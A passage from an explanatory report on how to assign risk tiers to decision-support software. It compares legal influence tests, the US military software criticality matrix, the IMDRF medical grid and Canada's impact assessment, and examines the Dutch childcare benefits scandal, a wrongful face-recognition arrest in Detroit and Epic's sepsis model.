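California's civil rights regulator uses a much broader definition for employment. Its rules, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or "facilitates human decision making" about one. They can therefore cover a CV-ranking tool with a careful human reviewer even when the state's privacy rules on automated decisions do not.

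Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covers AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a "substantial factor" in one. An output is a substantial factor if it assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. The output doesn't have to be the main reason for the decision, and the law doesn't require proof that it changed a particular case. The legislature postponed the law's duties in 2025 and took up a replacement in 2026. Anyone who assigns tiers in Colorado should check the wording in force, since replacing "capable of altering" with a stricter test would exclude many advisory tools.

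### From the narrowest test to the widest

The table ranks the tests by how much influence an output must have before the test applies. The last three columns don't account for which sectors and organisations each law covers, and they treat an investigation as serious enough to count.

| Test | Influence needed | Benefits scorer now | Scorer with the fuller check | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
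| California privacy rules | Output replaces human decision-making | Yes | No | No |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Decision is solely automated, or the decider draws strongly on a score | Yes | Probably not | No |
| US memo M-25-21 | Output is a principal basis for the decision | Yes | Arguable | No |
| EU AI Act | Output materially influences the decision | Yes | Yes | No, if it gives only general references |
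| Colorado, 2024 wording | Output assists and could alter the outcome | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| California employment rules | Output facilitates a human decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff decide with its help |

Article 22 is only slightly narrower than the federal memo, since a score that a lender draws strongly on could easily be the principal basis for a refusal. It is narrower because its text still requires a solely automated decision, and the SCHUFA judgment extends that text only to scores that more or less determine the outcome.

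The benefits scorer as it runs now meets even the narrowest test, because no person chooses the claims. Its output therefore counts as at least part of a decision under all six tests. The tests give different results for the scorer with the fuller check, where officers reject some outputs but the score still determines which claims they look at.

For an organisation's own tiers, material influence seems the most useful threshold. If reviewers do some real work, the narrower tests can miss a scorer that shapes thousands of cases. The "facilitates" test covers almost any software that an official consults, including a search engine, so it does little to separate tools that need scrutiny from those that don't. To test for material influence, an assessor can take some past cases and ask the staff involved what they would have done if the output had been different. If they often say they would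 have acted differently, the output has material influence.

These rules also limit who and what they cover, and those limits can matter more than a system's influence on a decision. The California privacy rules apply to businesses making decisions about finance, housing, education, work and healthcare, so they don't apply to a public benefits agency, however it uses its scores. M-25-21 covers only federal agencies. The AI Act's material influence test applies only to systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III.

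### What a list of purposes misses

The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering. EU law requires the firm to look for it, so the firm is acting on its own behalf and not for the police. The system is therefore not high-risk under the law enforcement part of Annex III. If a public authority had asked the firm to help in specific cases, the firm would be acting on the authority's behalf, and this exclusion would not apply.

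The difference between the two situations may matter little to a client whom the software wrongly flags. In either case, the firm may report the client to the authorities or stop working for them, and the client may never learn why. The software could be read-only in both situations, use the same data and raise the same alert.

The draft counts a bank account as an essential private service, but software that looks for money laundering falls under the credit-scoring entry in Annex III only if the bank also uses it to evaluate creditworthiness. Software that isn't high-risk under that entry could therefore raise a false alert that leads a bank to close someone's account, which might harm them more than a refused loan.

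Fraud scoring shows the problem most clearly, because similar software gets different treatment in different organisations.

| Who scores people for fraud | Treatment under the draft's section on services and benefits |
|---|---|
| Benefits agency, on benefit applications | High-risk |
| Tax office, on requests for tax remission | Outside the benefits entry, because tax remission is not a benefit |
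| Lender, on loan applications | Outside the credit entry, which has an exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Health insurer, on claims | Outside the insurance entry if it only checks whether claims are valid |

Some of these differences have a sensible explanation. In the draft, the typical lender's tool detects forged payslips and identity documents, which an official can often check directly. People who claim benefits also tend to depend on them. But the lender's exception also covers suspicious patterns in applicants' data, and an applicant wrongly flagged for one may lose a mortgage. An insured patient whose claim stalls may have to pay for treatment or go without it.

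The European Commission also says in its discussion of insurance that fraud detection systems in general should not be high-risk. This is hard to reconcile with its classification of a fraud-flagging tool for benefits as high-risk because of how a flag affects the applicant. The same reasoning would apply to a loan or an insurance claim, but the Annex III entries for those don't include that effect as a criterion.

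The Act also leaves out software that isn't AI. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If officials wrote a dozen fixed rules for the benefits scorer and added up the points in a spreadsheet, the scorer would probably fall outside the Act, even though officers would still investigate the top 2%. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

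Purpose lists let a provider classify a system before anyone uses it, when no figures exist on how often officials follow its advice. They are also harder to evade than a review process, because an agency can't get its scorer off the list by hiring a reviewer who approves everything. The list can grow, since the European Commission must review it every year and can add new uses under certain conditions.

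An organisation can get most of these advantages by treating the list as a minimum. If a system's purpose is on the list and no exemption applies, the system goes into a high tier without further argument about influence. If the purpose isn't on the list, the assessor still has to trace what happens after each output. At the accounting firm, the assessor would find out how many alerts lead to a report, who checks the alerts first, and what happens to a client who has done nothing wrong.

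## Rating consequence and combining it with autonomy

After tracing what follows from an output, the assessor rates how bad that would be if the output were wrong. Consequence has four parts: severity, reversibility, duration and the number of people affected. An assessor should write down all four before choosing a single rating, because a label such as "moderate" could describe either a system that slightly inconveniences thousands of people or one that ruins a single person.

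### Severity, reversibility, duration and number

Severity is how badly an error can hurt one person. The assessor should record the worst realistic outcome rather than the average one, and note how common it seems to be. Most honest claimants whom the benefits scorer sends for investigation may lose only an afternoon finding documents, but a few could lose their homes if the agency withholds payment during the investigation.

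Reversibility is easy to misjudge because undoing an action doesn't always undo its effect. An official can restore a benefit in a few minutes and the agency can pay the arrears, but if the claimant's landlord has already evicted her, the arrears won't get her flat back. OpenAI's tool ratings and the proposed reversibleHint label both concern the tool's own action, but to set a tier, the assessor should compare the claimant's position after the correction with the position she would have been in without the error.

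Duration needs its own entry because a reversible harm can still last a long time. A claimant who waits eight months for her arrears has to live without that money in the meantime. An investigation that stays on her record can affect her for years.

The number of people affected depends on what goes wrong. One mistyped income affects one household, but a fault in the scorer's formula, such as the misread form field described earlier, could misdirect most of the year's 2,000 investigations. Officers who pick cases by judgment also make mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one. The assessor should therefore count the people a repeated fault could affect before anyone noticed it.

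| System | Worst realistic harm to one person | Can anyone reverse the effect? | Duration | Reach of a repeated fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits scorer | Weeks without income, perhaps eviction | Arrears yes, eviction no | Weeks to years | Up to 2,000 investigations a year |
| Policy search tool | A wrong answer about a rule | Usually | Until someone opens the rule | Everyone who asks the same question |
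| Mailbox assistant | Stolen mail, perhaps a lost account | No, once data has left | Possibly years | One owner and their correspondents |
| Spam sorter | A message missed or answered late | Yes, unless a deadline passes | Usually days | One owner |
| Refund agent | The shop wrongly pays out $50 | Only if the customer returns it | Until then | 10,000 payments overnight |

### Severity and software control in the US military

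The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) is a standard for finding hazards in military equipment and reducing their risks. It covers accidental death, injury, illness, and damage to property or the environment, so a needless fraud investigation is outside its scope. Its method is still useful for other systems because it combines consequence with how much control the software has, and sets explicit rules for software that only displays information.

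An assessor puts each hazard in the most severe category for which it meets at least one criterion.

| Severity category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant damage | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant damage | $1 million to under $10 million |
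| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate damage | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal damage | Under $100,000 |

The table mixes the four parts of consequence. "Permanent" concerns duration, "at least three people" concerns the number of people, and reversibility appears only in the environmental column. Combining them saves time but hides which part led to the rating.

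For hazards in general, engineers combine severity with the probability of an accident. The Department of Defense doesn't rely on that method for software, because it considers the failure probability of a single software function difficult to determine at best and doesn't accept historical data as a basis for estimating it. Instead, engineers combine severity with one of five software control categories, where category 1 means the software has the most control.

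| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way for anyone to detect a fault and intervene before an accident |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must immediately take a predetermined action |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions; in both cases, independent backups exist for each hazard |
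| 4. Influential | Generates safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions, but no operator action is necessary to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no information that matters to safety |

Suppose a program reads the pressure in a tank and shows an alarm, and the operator must then open a valve within two minutes. The program can't open the valve itself, but it still counts as semi-autonomous because a late or missing alarm could lead to an explosion. A second program, which charts last month's pressures for an engineer planning maintenance, would probably count as influential. Both programs are read-only, so a list of their action rights couldn't distinguish them.

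Category 4, "influential", is narrower than its name suggests because it covers only "safety-related" information. The Department of Defense uses that term for hazards of marginal or negligible severity, and calls information about critical and catastrophic hazards "safety-critical". So a program whose errors could kill someone doesn't belong in category 4 just because an operator makes the decision. It qualifies for category 3 if independent backups exist. If there are no backups and the operator doesn't have to act immediately, none of the definitions quite fits, and category 2 seems the safer choice.

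In *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) found almost no guidance on assigning a control category beyond the definitions themselves, and proposed some rules. An engineer with no other information starts at category 1, the strictest, and moves a function to a less strict category only if its design matches that category's description. Missing information therefore leads to more testing. If several parts of a system share a function, the function gets the strictest category that any of them would give it.

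The two ratings meet in a matrix, which gives each software function a criticality index from 1 (strictest) to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

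The index determines how much work engineers must do on the software.

| Index | Required work | Risk on record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | The same without the code | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
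| 5 | None | None |

A program manager who doesn't want to pay for the analysis must have the risk in the last column formally assessed for acceptance, which leaves a record with someone's name on it.

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities explain how to determine severity in a 2018 guide to applying the standard, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E*. Engineers consider four ways each function could fail: it doesn't run, it gives a wrong or partial result, it runs out of sequence, or it runs at the wrong time. They rate the consequence of each failure and use the worst rating as the severity, without lowering it for any safeguards. If the benefits scorer failed to produce a list for a week, honest claimants would avoid an investigation, so its severity rating comes from wrong scores.

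These definitions are from the 2012 text. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a version amended in September 2023 as the most current. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) links that amendment to the department's work on civilian harm and reports that reviewers had identified 62 gaps in the standard, so a new edition may follow.

### The medical regulators' grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that has a medical purpose but isn't part of a physical device. It sorts this software into four categories, based on the patient's condition and how the software's information is meant to be used. Category IV has the highest impact.

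| Use of the information | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform clinical management | I | I | II |
| Drive clinical management | I | II | III |
| Treat or diagnose | II | III | IV |

Information is used to "treat or diagnose" if it leads to immediate or near-term action. It "drives" management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency. It "informs" management if it sets out options or collects data without leading to immediate or near-term action. A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health.

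Software that can't do anything to a patient can therefore reach the top category. IMDRF gives the example of a program that analyses scans of stroke patients to distinguish a blocked blood vessel from a bleeding one. The program only produces a finding, but doctors use it to quickly decide whether to give a clot-dissolving drug. Although the program informs a diagnosis in the everyday sense, it belongs under "treat or diagnose" in the grid, because software under "inform clinical management" can't go above category II even if the patient may die.

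Two of the examples involve skin lesions. A program that determines whether a lesion is malignant is in category IV, while one that supplies pictures and growth measurements to supplement a doctor's other information is in category III. The category depends on the patient's condition as well as the software's use. Software that predicts a person's risk of disease is in category III for colorectal cancer in a high-risk population, category II for stroke or heart disease, and category I for migraine in healthy people.

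The grid partly accounts for how hard an output is to check. IMDRF notes that time pressure in critical conditions can affect a user's ability to reflect on the information. If members of the public use software for a serious condition without a specialist's support, it counts as software for a critical condition.

However, the category depends on the manufacturer's stated use, so it doesn't change if doctors rely on the software more than intended. A program described as an aid to diagnosis gets a category one step lower than one described as diagnosing the same condition. Given the mammogram experiment, that lower category is hard to justify without evidence of how doctors use the product.

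The framework isn't a regulatory classification. The US FDA reproduces the grid in *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, and IMDRF (2025), a later document on software-specific risk, refers to it.

### Canada's points system

Canadian departments add up points instead of looking up a cell in a table. The May 2026 version of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment has 65 risk questions covering six areas.

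| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment, including their reversibility and duration. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, or how the department manages the risks. If the department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

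| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Suppose a Canadian department runs the benefits scorer and its answers add up to 90 of 169 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. The department has 61 of 77 mitigation points, or 79%, so it gets no deduction. One more mitigation point would bring it to 80.5% and cut its risk score by 15%, to 76.5. That is 45% of 169, which is Level II. Under the 2023 text of the directive, that one point would remove the need for the deputy head's approval.

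The deduction would be reasonable if the mitigation points showed that fewer people were likely to be harmed. The Government of Canada awards these points for consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, including audit trails and a process for challenging decisions. These measures can help claimants, but a department could have all of them while its officers approve every score without reading the file.

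Adding points also lets low scores in some areas offset a high score in another. A system that scored the maximum 52 points for impact and 8 for the decision, but nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. No real system would score zero in every other area, but the data questions together carry slightly more weight than the questions about what happens to people.

The Canadian scheme is stronger on coverage. According to the Government of Canada, the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision, as long as a system supplies a score, summary, recommendation or other information for it. It covers, for example, software that scores clients, estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction or recommends approving a benefit, but not email spam filters. The benefits scorer would therefore need an assessment and the spam sorter wouldn't, which reverses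 their order under Huang's rights score.

The directive also covers fixed rules written by people if the rules assist or replace an official's judgment. It covers trials whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, so a department couldn't avoid the assessment by calling the first year of the benefits scorer a read-only pilot.

### Table, product or highest rating

A lookup table lets its designer set each combination separately. In the military matrix, a function of negligible severity gets an index of 4 whether it is autonomous or influential, because full control over something harmless does no harm. For catastrophic hazards, the index runs from 1 for autonomous functions to 3 for influential ones. The designer has to justify each cell but doesn't have to treat the ratings as measurements.

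Multiplying category numbers requires treating them as quantities, which they are not. Tran and colleagues write software risk as severity × control category × level of rigour, where rigour is the amount of safety analysis and testing. They probably mean this as shorthand, since multiplying the standard's category numbers gives poor results. The product is 4 for an influential function with a catastrophic hazard (4 × 1), a semi-autonomous function with a critical hazard (2 × 2) and an autonomous function with a negligible hazard (1 × 4), but the matrix gives these functions indices of 3, 2 and 4.

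The category numbers are also spaced wrongly for multiplication, because they change by one at each step while the financial thresholds change by a factor of ten. To get a meaningful product, an assessor would have to multiply each financial amount by its estimated probability.

Taking the highest rating works well when the ratings are of the same kind. IMDRF uses this rule for software with several uses, so a program for both minor and critical conditions gets the category for the critical ones. But the rule is a poor way to combine autonomy with consequence, because the spam sorter's high autonomy would put it in the top tier even though hiding a message seldom does much harm. The rule's one advantage is that a system with severe consequences stays in the top tier however much review its owner claims to do.

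### Cox's critique and a reply

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines tables that set priorities by combining a frequency rating with a severity rating. Cox names 882C, an earlier edition of the US military standard, among the documents that encouraged organisations to use such tables, and says little research has tested whether they improve decisions. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that many people believe a matrix ranks risks in the same order as a calculation would.

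The military's general risk matrix can give a higher rating to a hazard with a smaller expected loss. Suppose a program defines "occasional" as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. One hazard has a probability of 1 in 500 and would cost $1.1 million, so its expected loss is $2,200. Another has a probability of 1 in 125 and would cost $900,000, so its expected loss is $7,200. Both are occasional, but the first is critical and gets a "serious" risk level, while the second is marginal and gets only "medium".

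Cox also worked out conditions a matrix must meet to be even roughly right. At a minimum, every risk in the top level should be larger than every risk in the bottom level. A top-level cell therefore can't share an edge with a bottom-level cell, because two hazards just on either side of that edge would have almost the same expected loss. It also can't be in the lowest-probability row, because that row includes hazards with almost no chance of happening. The military's general matrix meets both conditions, so the reversal in the example affects only its middle levels.

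The software criticality matrix has no probability axis, and the Department of Defense states that it isn't an assessment of risk, so the conditions don't apply to it directly. Sharp thresholds are still a problem, though. An autonomous function that could cause a loss of $999,999 has an index of 3. If it could cause a loss of $1,000,000, the index is 1, and engineers must also analyse the design and code.

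Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices but accepts that inexperienced or biased people can get misleading ratings from them. He values matrices for helping people set priorities consistently and for prompting discussion, which he says is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a later article, he agrees with most of the critics' findings but objects that they test poorly defined matrices separately from the information people put into them. He compares this to finding a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't show how people use the drug.

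His reply is convincing about how people use matrices, but it doesn't solve the problem in the example, where the inputs were exact and the order was still wrong. Wall (2011) says in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that people often defend matrices as the only approach available. The benefits agency has an alternative once it has run the review test. It can estimate how many honest claimants would still face investigation under each kind of check, and count how many of them miss payments. It should compare those numbers directly and use a matrix only to decide how much testing and approval the scorer needs.

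### The five systems by both methods

An assessor can use the military matrix to rate the five invented systems if its severity categories are adapted to other kinds of harm. Here, a harm is critical if it does serious, lasting damage to someone's life, such as the loss of a home. It is marginal if it does limited damage that may take weeks or longer to put right, and negligible if it is an inconvenience. The financial thresholds stay the same. The ratings below assume that the benefits agency withholds payment during an investigation and that officers investigate the whole list without checking it first.

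| System | Severity | Control category | Criticality index (1 is strictest) | Huang's rights score (9 is strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits scorer | Critical | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Refund agent | Marginal | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Mailbox assistant | Marginal | 1 for opening links, 4 for summaries | 3 | 1 |
| Spam sorter | Negligible | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Policy search tool | Negligible | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The benefits scorer ranks in the middle by action rights but at the top when autonomy and consequence are combined. It controls no equipment, but the standing rule triggers an investigation for each high score, and the process includes no planned point at which someone could stop a mistaken one. The severity rating depends on the agency's payment policy. If the agency kept paying claimants while it investigated and asked only for another payslip, the severity would be marginal and the index would be 3.

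The refund agent's severity is marginal because the overnight fault, which pays 10,000 wrong refunds, would lose $500,000. With the payment system's limit of $2,000 a day, the loss would be only $60,000 even if nobody noticed the fault for 30 days. The severity would then be negligible, and the index would be 4.

The mailbox assistant shows why the assessor should rate each function separately and keep the strictest index. Its summaries fall in the "influential" control category because a wrong one does nothing until the owner acts on it. Its link opener is in category 1 because it can send private text to a stranger before anyone notices. Huang's score doesn't reflect this because the assistant's permissions list describes opening a link as a read. The military standard wouldn't reveal it either, because it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. The rating therefore depends on the assessor having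 already found the hidden right to send.

The spam sorter has the least certain rating. Moving a message back to the inbox is easy, but it doesn't help if the message contained a deadline that has passed. An assessor who followed the military rule and rated the worst case might choose marginal severity, which would raise the index to 3, still well below the benefits scorer. The policy search tool stays at 4 even if its answers could cause marginal harm, provided the staff who use it make the decisions themselves.

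### The benefits scorer with review on trust

This method can fail on the condition about staff. Suppose the agency adds the three-minute check and writes in its paperwork that "an officer reviews every flagged claim before an investigation begins". A hurried assessor might see that the scorer supplies information to a human decision-maker and choose "influential". With critical severity, the index would be 4, the same as for the policy search tool.

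The scorer does not qualify as influential software, which must not require anyone to act to avoid the harm, because the investigation goes ahead unless an officer drops the claim. The harm is also too severe for "safety-related" information. The assessor might then choose category 3, reasoning that the officer must complete the command and is an independent safeguard against a wrong score. This gives an index of 3, the most favourable rating the scorer could reasonably get if its review were effective.

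The review test gives a different result. The three-minute check missed at least 93% of the claims that officers could have cleared, so it provides almost no effective review, and the scorer belongs in category 1 with an index of 1.

| Review of the scorer's list | Clearable claims dropped | Control category | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed effective, from the paperwork | Not measured | 3 | 3 |
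| Three-minute check, after the test | At most 7% | 1 | 1 |
| Fuller check, after the test | About 75% | 2 | 2 |

The fuller check doesn't justify category 3 either, because about 550 honest claimants would still face investigation. Tran and colleagues reserve that category for systems whose backups can control every identified hazard. Category 2 allows safeguards that only partly reduce the harm, and it gives an index of 2.

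Schemes based on autonomy and consequence can therefore under-tier advice too. The scorer's software, rights and consequences stayed the same, but its index changed from 3 to 1 depending on whether the assessor believed the paperwork or tested the review. A written assurance about oversight at least can't change a permissions list.

An assessor can guard against this by starting at control category 1 and giving credit for review only after the test. The Department of Defense puts procedures and training, which depend on people following instructions, in its least effective group of measures, after design changes, engineered safety features and warning devices. It advises against relying on that group alone for critical or catastrophic hazards. An officer's check of a list is a procedure. The agency could instead change the design so that it keeps paying claimants until an investigation finds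 fraud, which would protect honest claimants' rent money even if the officer missed the error.

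## Read-only tools that drove consequential decisions

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a real system much like the benefits scorer to pick out benefit claims for staff to check. The system became part of a scandal over false accusations of fraud that brought down the government. A face search in Detroit and a hospital alarm for sepsis have also had serious effects on people. According to published accounts, all three tools only read data and return a score or a likely match, so a scheme based on action rights alone would put them in its lowest tier.

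### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Netherlands helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. It pays in advance and checks later, so a parent whose claim contains an error can owe a large sum. In 2013 the tax authority's benefits department introduced a "risk classification model" for childcare and rent benefits, partly to catch errors before the debts grew.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model and described how it worked in a 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax agency trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. Each month the model read new claims and changes to existing ones, and gave each claim a score between 0 and 1 based on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Staff checked the highest-scoring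 claims by hand.

The investigators got two accounts of the cut-off. One employee said that staff received the 100 highest-scoring claims, while the agency had written that it aimed to check every claim scoring above 0.8 and then some of the next highest. The agency's account seems closer, because it later counted about 26,000 selected childcare claims, or more than 300 a month.

Staff could look at what the parent had entered, phone them or ask for documents, but they could not see which indicators had produced the score. An officer could therefore decide that a claim was correct without being able to judge whether the model's selection of it was justified.

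Selection for a check affected parents before any officer opened the file, although the model never determined whether they were entitled to money. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the agency's own study of the consequences, explains that parents with a new claim had to wait for their money until the check was over. Parents who had only reported a change kept receiving the old amount during the check.

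Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the selected claims. In 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases (12%), the parent also got a label for "intent or gross negligence", which could rule out a personal repayment plan. In some periods the agency applied this label to every debt above a certain amount, so it didn't always reflect a judgment about the parent.

Until October 2018, not having Dutch nationality raised a claim's score. The agency dropped this indicator only because it no longer helped to predict errors, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later ruled that its use had been unlawful and discriminatory. In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister reported that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the roughly 79,000 people whom staff had checked (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). Another indicator,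 based on how long someone had held a Dutch citizen number, was linked to nationality.

The model only read claims and returned scores, so an assessor who set tiers by action rights would have put it in the same tier as the policy search tool. Under the EU's AI Act, a similar system would be high-risk.

### How much of the harm came from the model

The benefits agency wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros. Some families also had their children taken into care. *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025) examines the lasting effects on those children. It is disputed how much of this harm the model caused.

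Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) is the best-known critique of the model. In its announcement of the report, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty said that racial profiling was part of the model's design and that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people "as a result". That makes the model sound like the main cause. But in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of answers for Dutch readers, Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, which fits the other evidence better.

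Much of that evidence concerns the rules. *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the report of a lower-house inquiry into thirty years of fraud policy, blames badly designed laws, ministers, the agency, the courts and parliament itself. It concludes that the state lost sight of the difference between fraud and a small mistake. For example, according to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, until the end of 2019 an officer could stop a parent's childcare benefit and reclaim it because some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. These rules applied regardless of how the claim had reached the officer.

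The agency also looked for fraud without the model. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team called CAF to look for organised fraud, often by investigating childcare providers and the parents who used them. As part of this work, staff searched databases by applicants' nationality, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens separately ruled that this was also discriminatory.

However, the model and the manual hunts overlapped. In December 2021 the government told parliament that CAF investigations within the agency had not used the model. It corrected this four months later, because staff had added risk scores to the files of a screening team that helped to start those investigations. The scores had also gone into projects with other public bodies. In a later review, the accountancy firm PwC concluded that this wider sharing had not directly led the agency to cut or stop benefits.

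The agency's figures put a rough limit on the model's share. The model selected claims from just over 80,000 people, and the government has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal. Some of the 5,500 may have been harmed in another way, such as by a CAF investigation. But the figure leaves out anyone the model harmed whom the government hasn't recognised, and anyone affected only because staff shared a score.

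Dienst Toeslagen also tested whether officers treated the model's selections more harshly than others. It compared 600 childcare files that the model had picked with 600 that staff had checked because the parents received large benefits. After excluding a subgroup made up entirely of recognised victims, it found 146 recognised victims among 500 people in the model's group and 145 among 500 in the other. In both groups, officers usually sent no reminder when a parent hadn't fully answered a request for documents. They sent one in 71 of 221 such cases in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the other.

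Two professors checked the study's design and results, but the study can't show that the model did no harm. The researchers sampled equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits for both groups, so the samples can't show whether benefits selected by the model were stopped more often. The agency had also picked the people in the comparison group as high-risk, so the study compares two ways of selecting people and doesn't show what would have happened to the same parents if nobody had selected them. Some would have kept their benefit, while others might have faced a larger debt at the end of the year.

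The rules seem to have determined how badly a check could end for parents, regardless of how the claim was selected. The model selected some of the claims for checking, and so determined which parents had to go through a check in those cases.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a camera in a Detroit watch store filmed a shoplifting suspect. According to EFF, a digital rights group, police put a blurry still from the video through face recognition software. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the search compared the still with stored photographs and returned Robert Williams's driving licence photo as a likely match. Williams was the wrong man, but officers arrested him at his home in front of his wife, daughters and neighbours.

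The search could not by itself lead to an arrest, and several people could have stopped the mistake. A detective had to apply for a warrant and a magistrate had to approve it. Williams sued the city, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups. The lawsuit, summarised in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the application. If so, the magistrate's review failed because that information was missing.

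Photo lineups, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from several pictures, can fail as a safeguard. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls a lineup "rigged" if it rests only on a face search, and says that this procedure led to every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology. Three such arrests are known, all of Black people. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches the police ran.

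Detroit settled in June 2024 and paid Williams $300,000. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) states that the city does not admit liability, so the court never ruled on the allegations. The city did agree to follow a new police directive on face recognition. ACLU of Michigan lists its main limits:

- Police may not arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one.
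- They may not hold a lineup based only on a face search. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
- Officers must have training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
- The city must audit every case since 2017 in which police used the technology to get an arrest warrant.

Police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers when they have used a face search, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Williams welcomed the limits but told reporters he would rather the police didn't use the technology at all.

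The settlement did not change the search tool's action rights. The tool can still read a photograph and return a name, so ranking it by those rights still puts it in the lowest tier. The settlement's limits all apply to what police do next, and the audit may show how often they got it wrong.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that reads a patient's record and scores the patient's risk of sepsis. Clinicians get an alert if the score passes a threshold.

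A clinician who gets an alert can examine the patient, order tests, and decide that the alert is wrong. If the model gives a low score to a patient who is developing sepsis, no alert appears, so the clinician has nothing to reject and the patient looks no more urgent than anyone else on the ward.

Hundreds of American hospitals installed the first version. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an outside test of it, one of several that found it poor at telling which patients would develop sepsis. Researchers usually measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

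One possible reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Clinicians often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score could stay low until somebody had noticed the problem.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four American health systems. The second version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and beat the first at every site. It also lost less accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old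 one.

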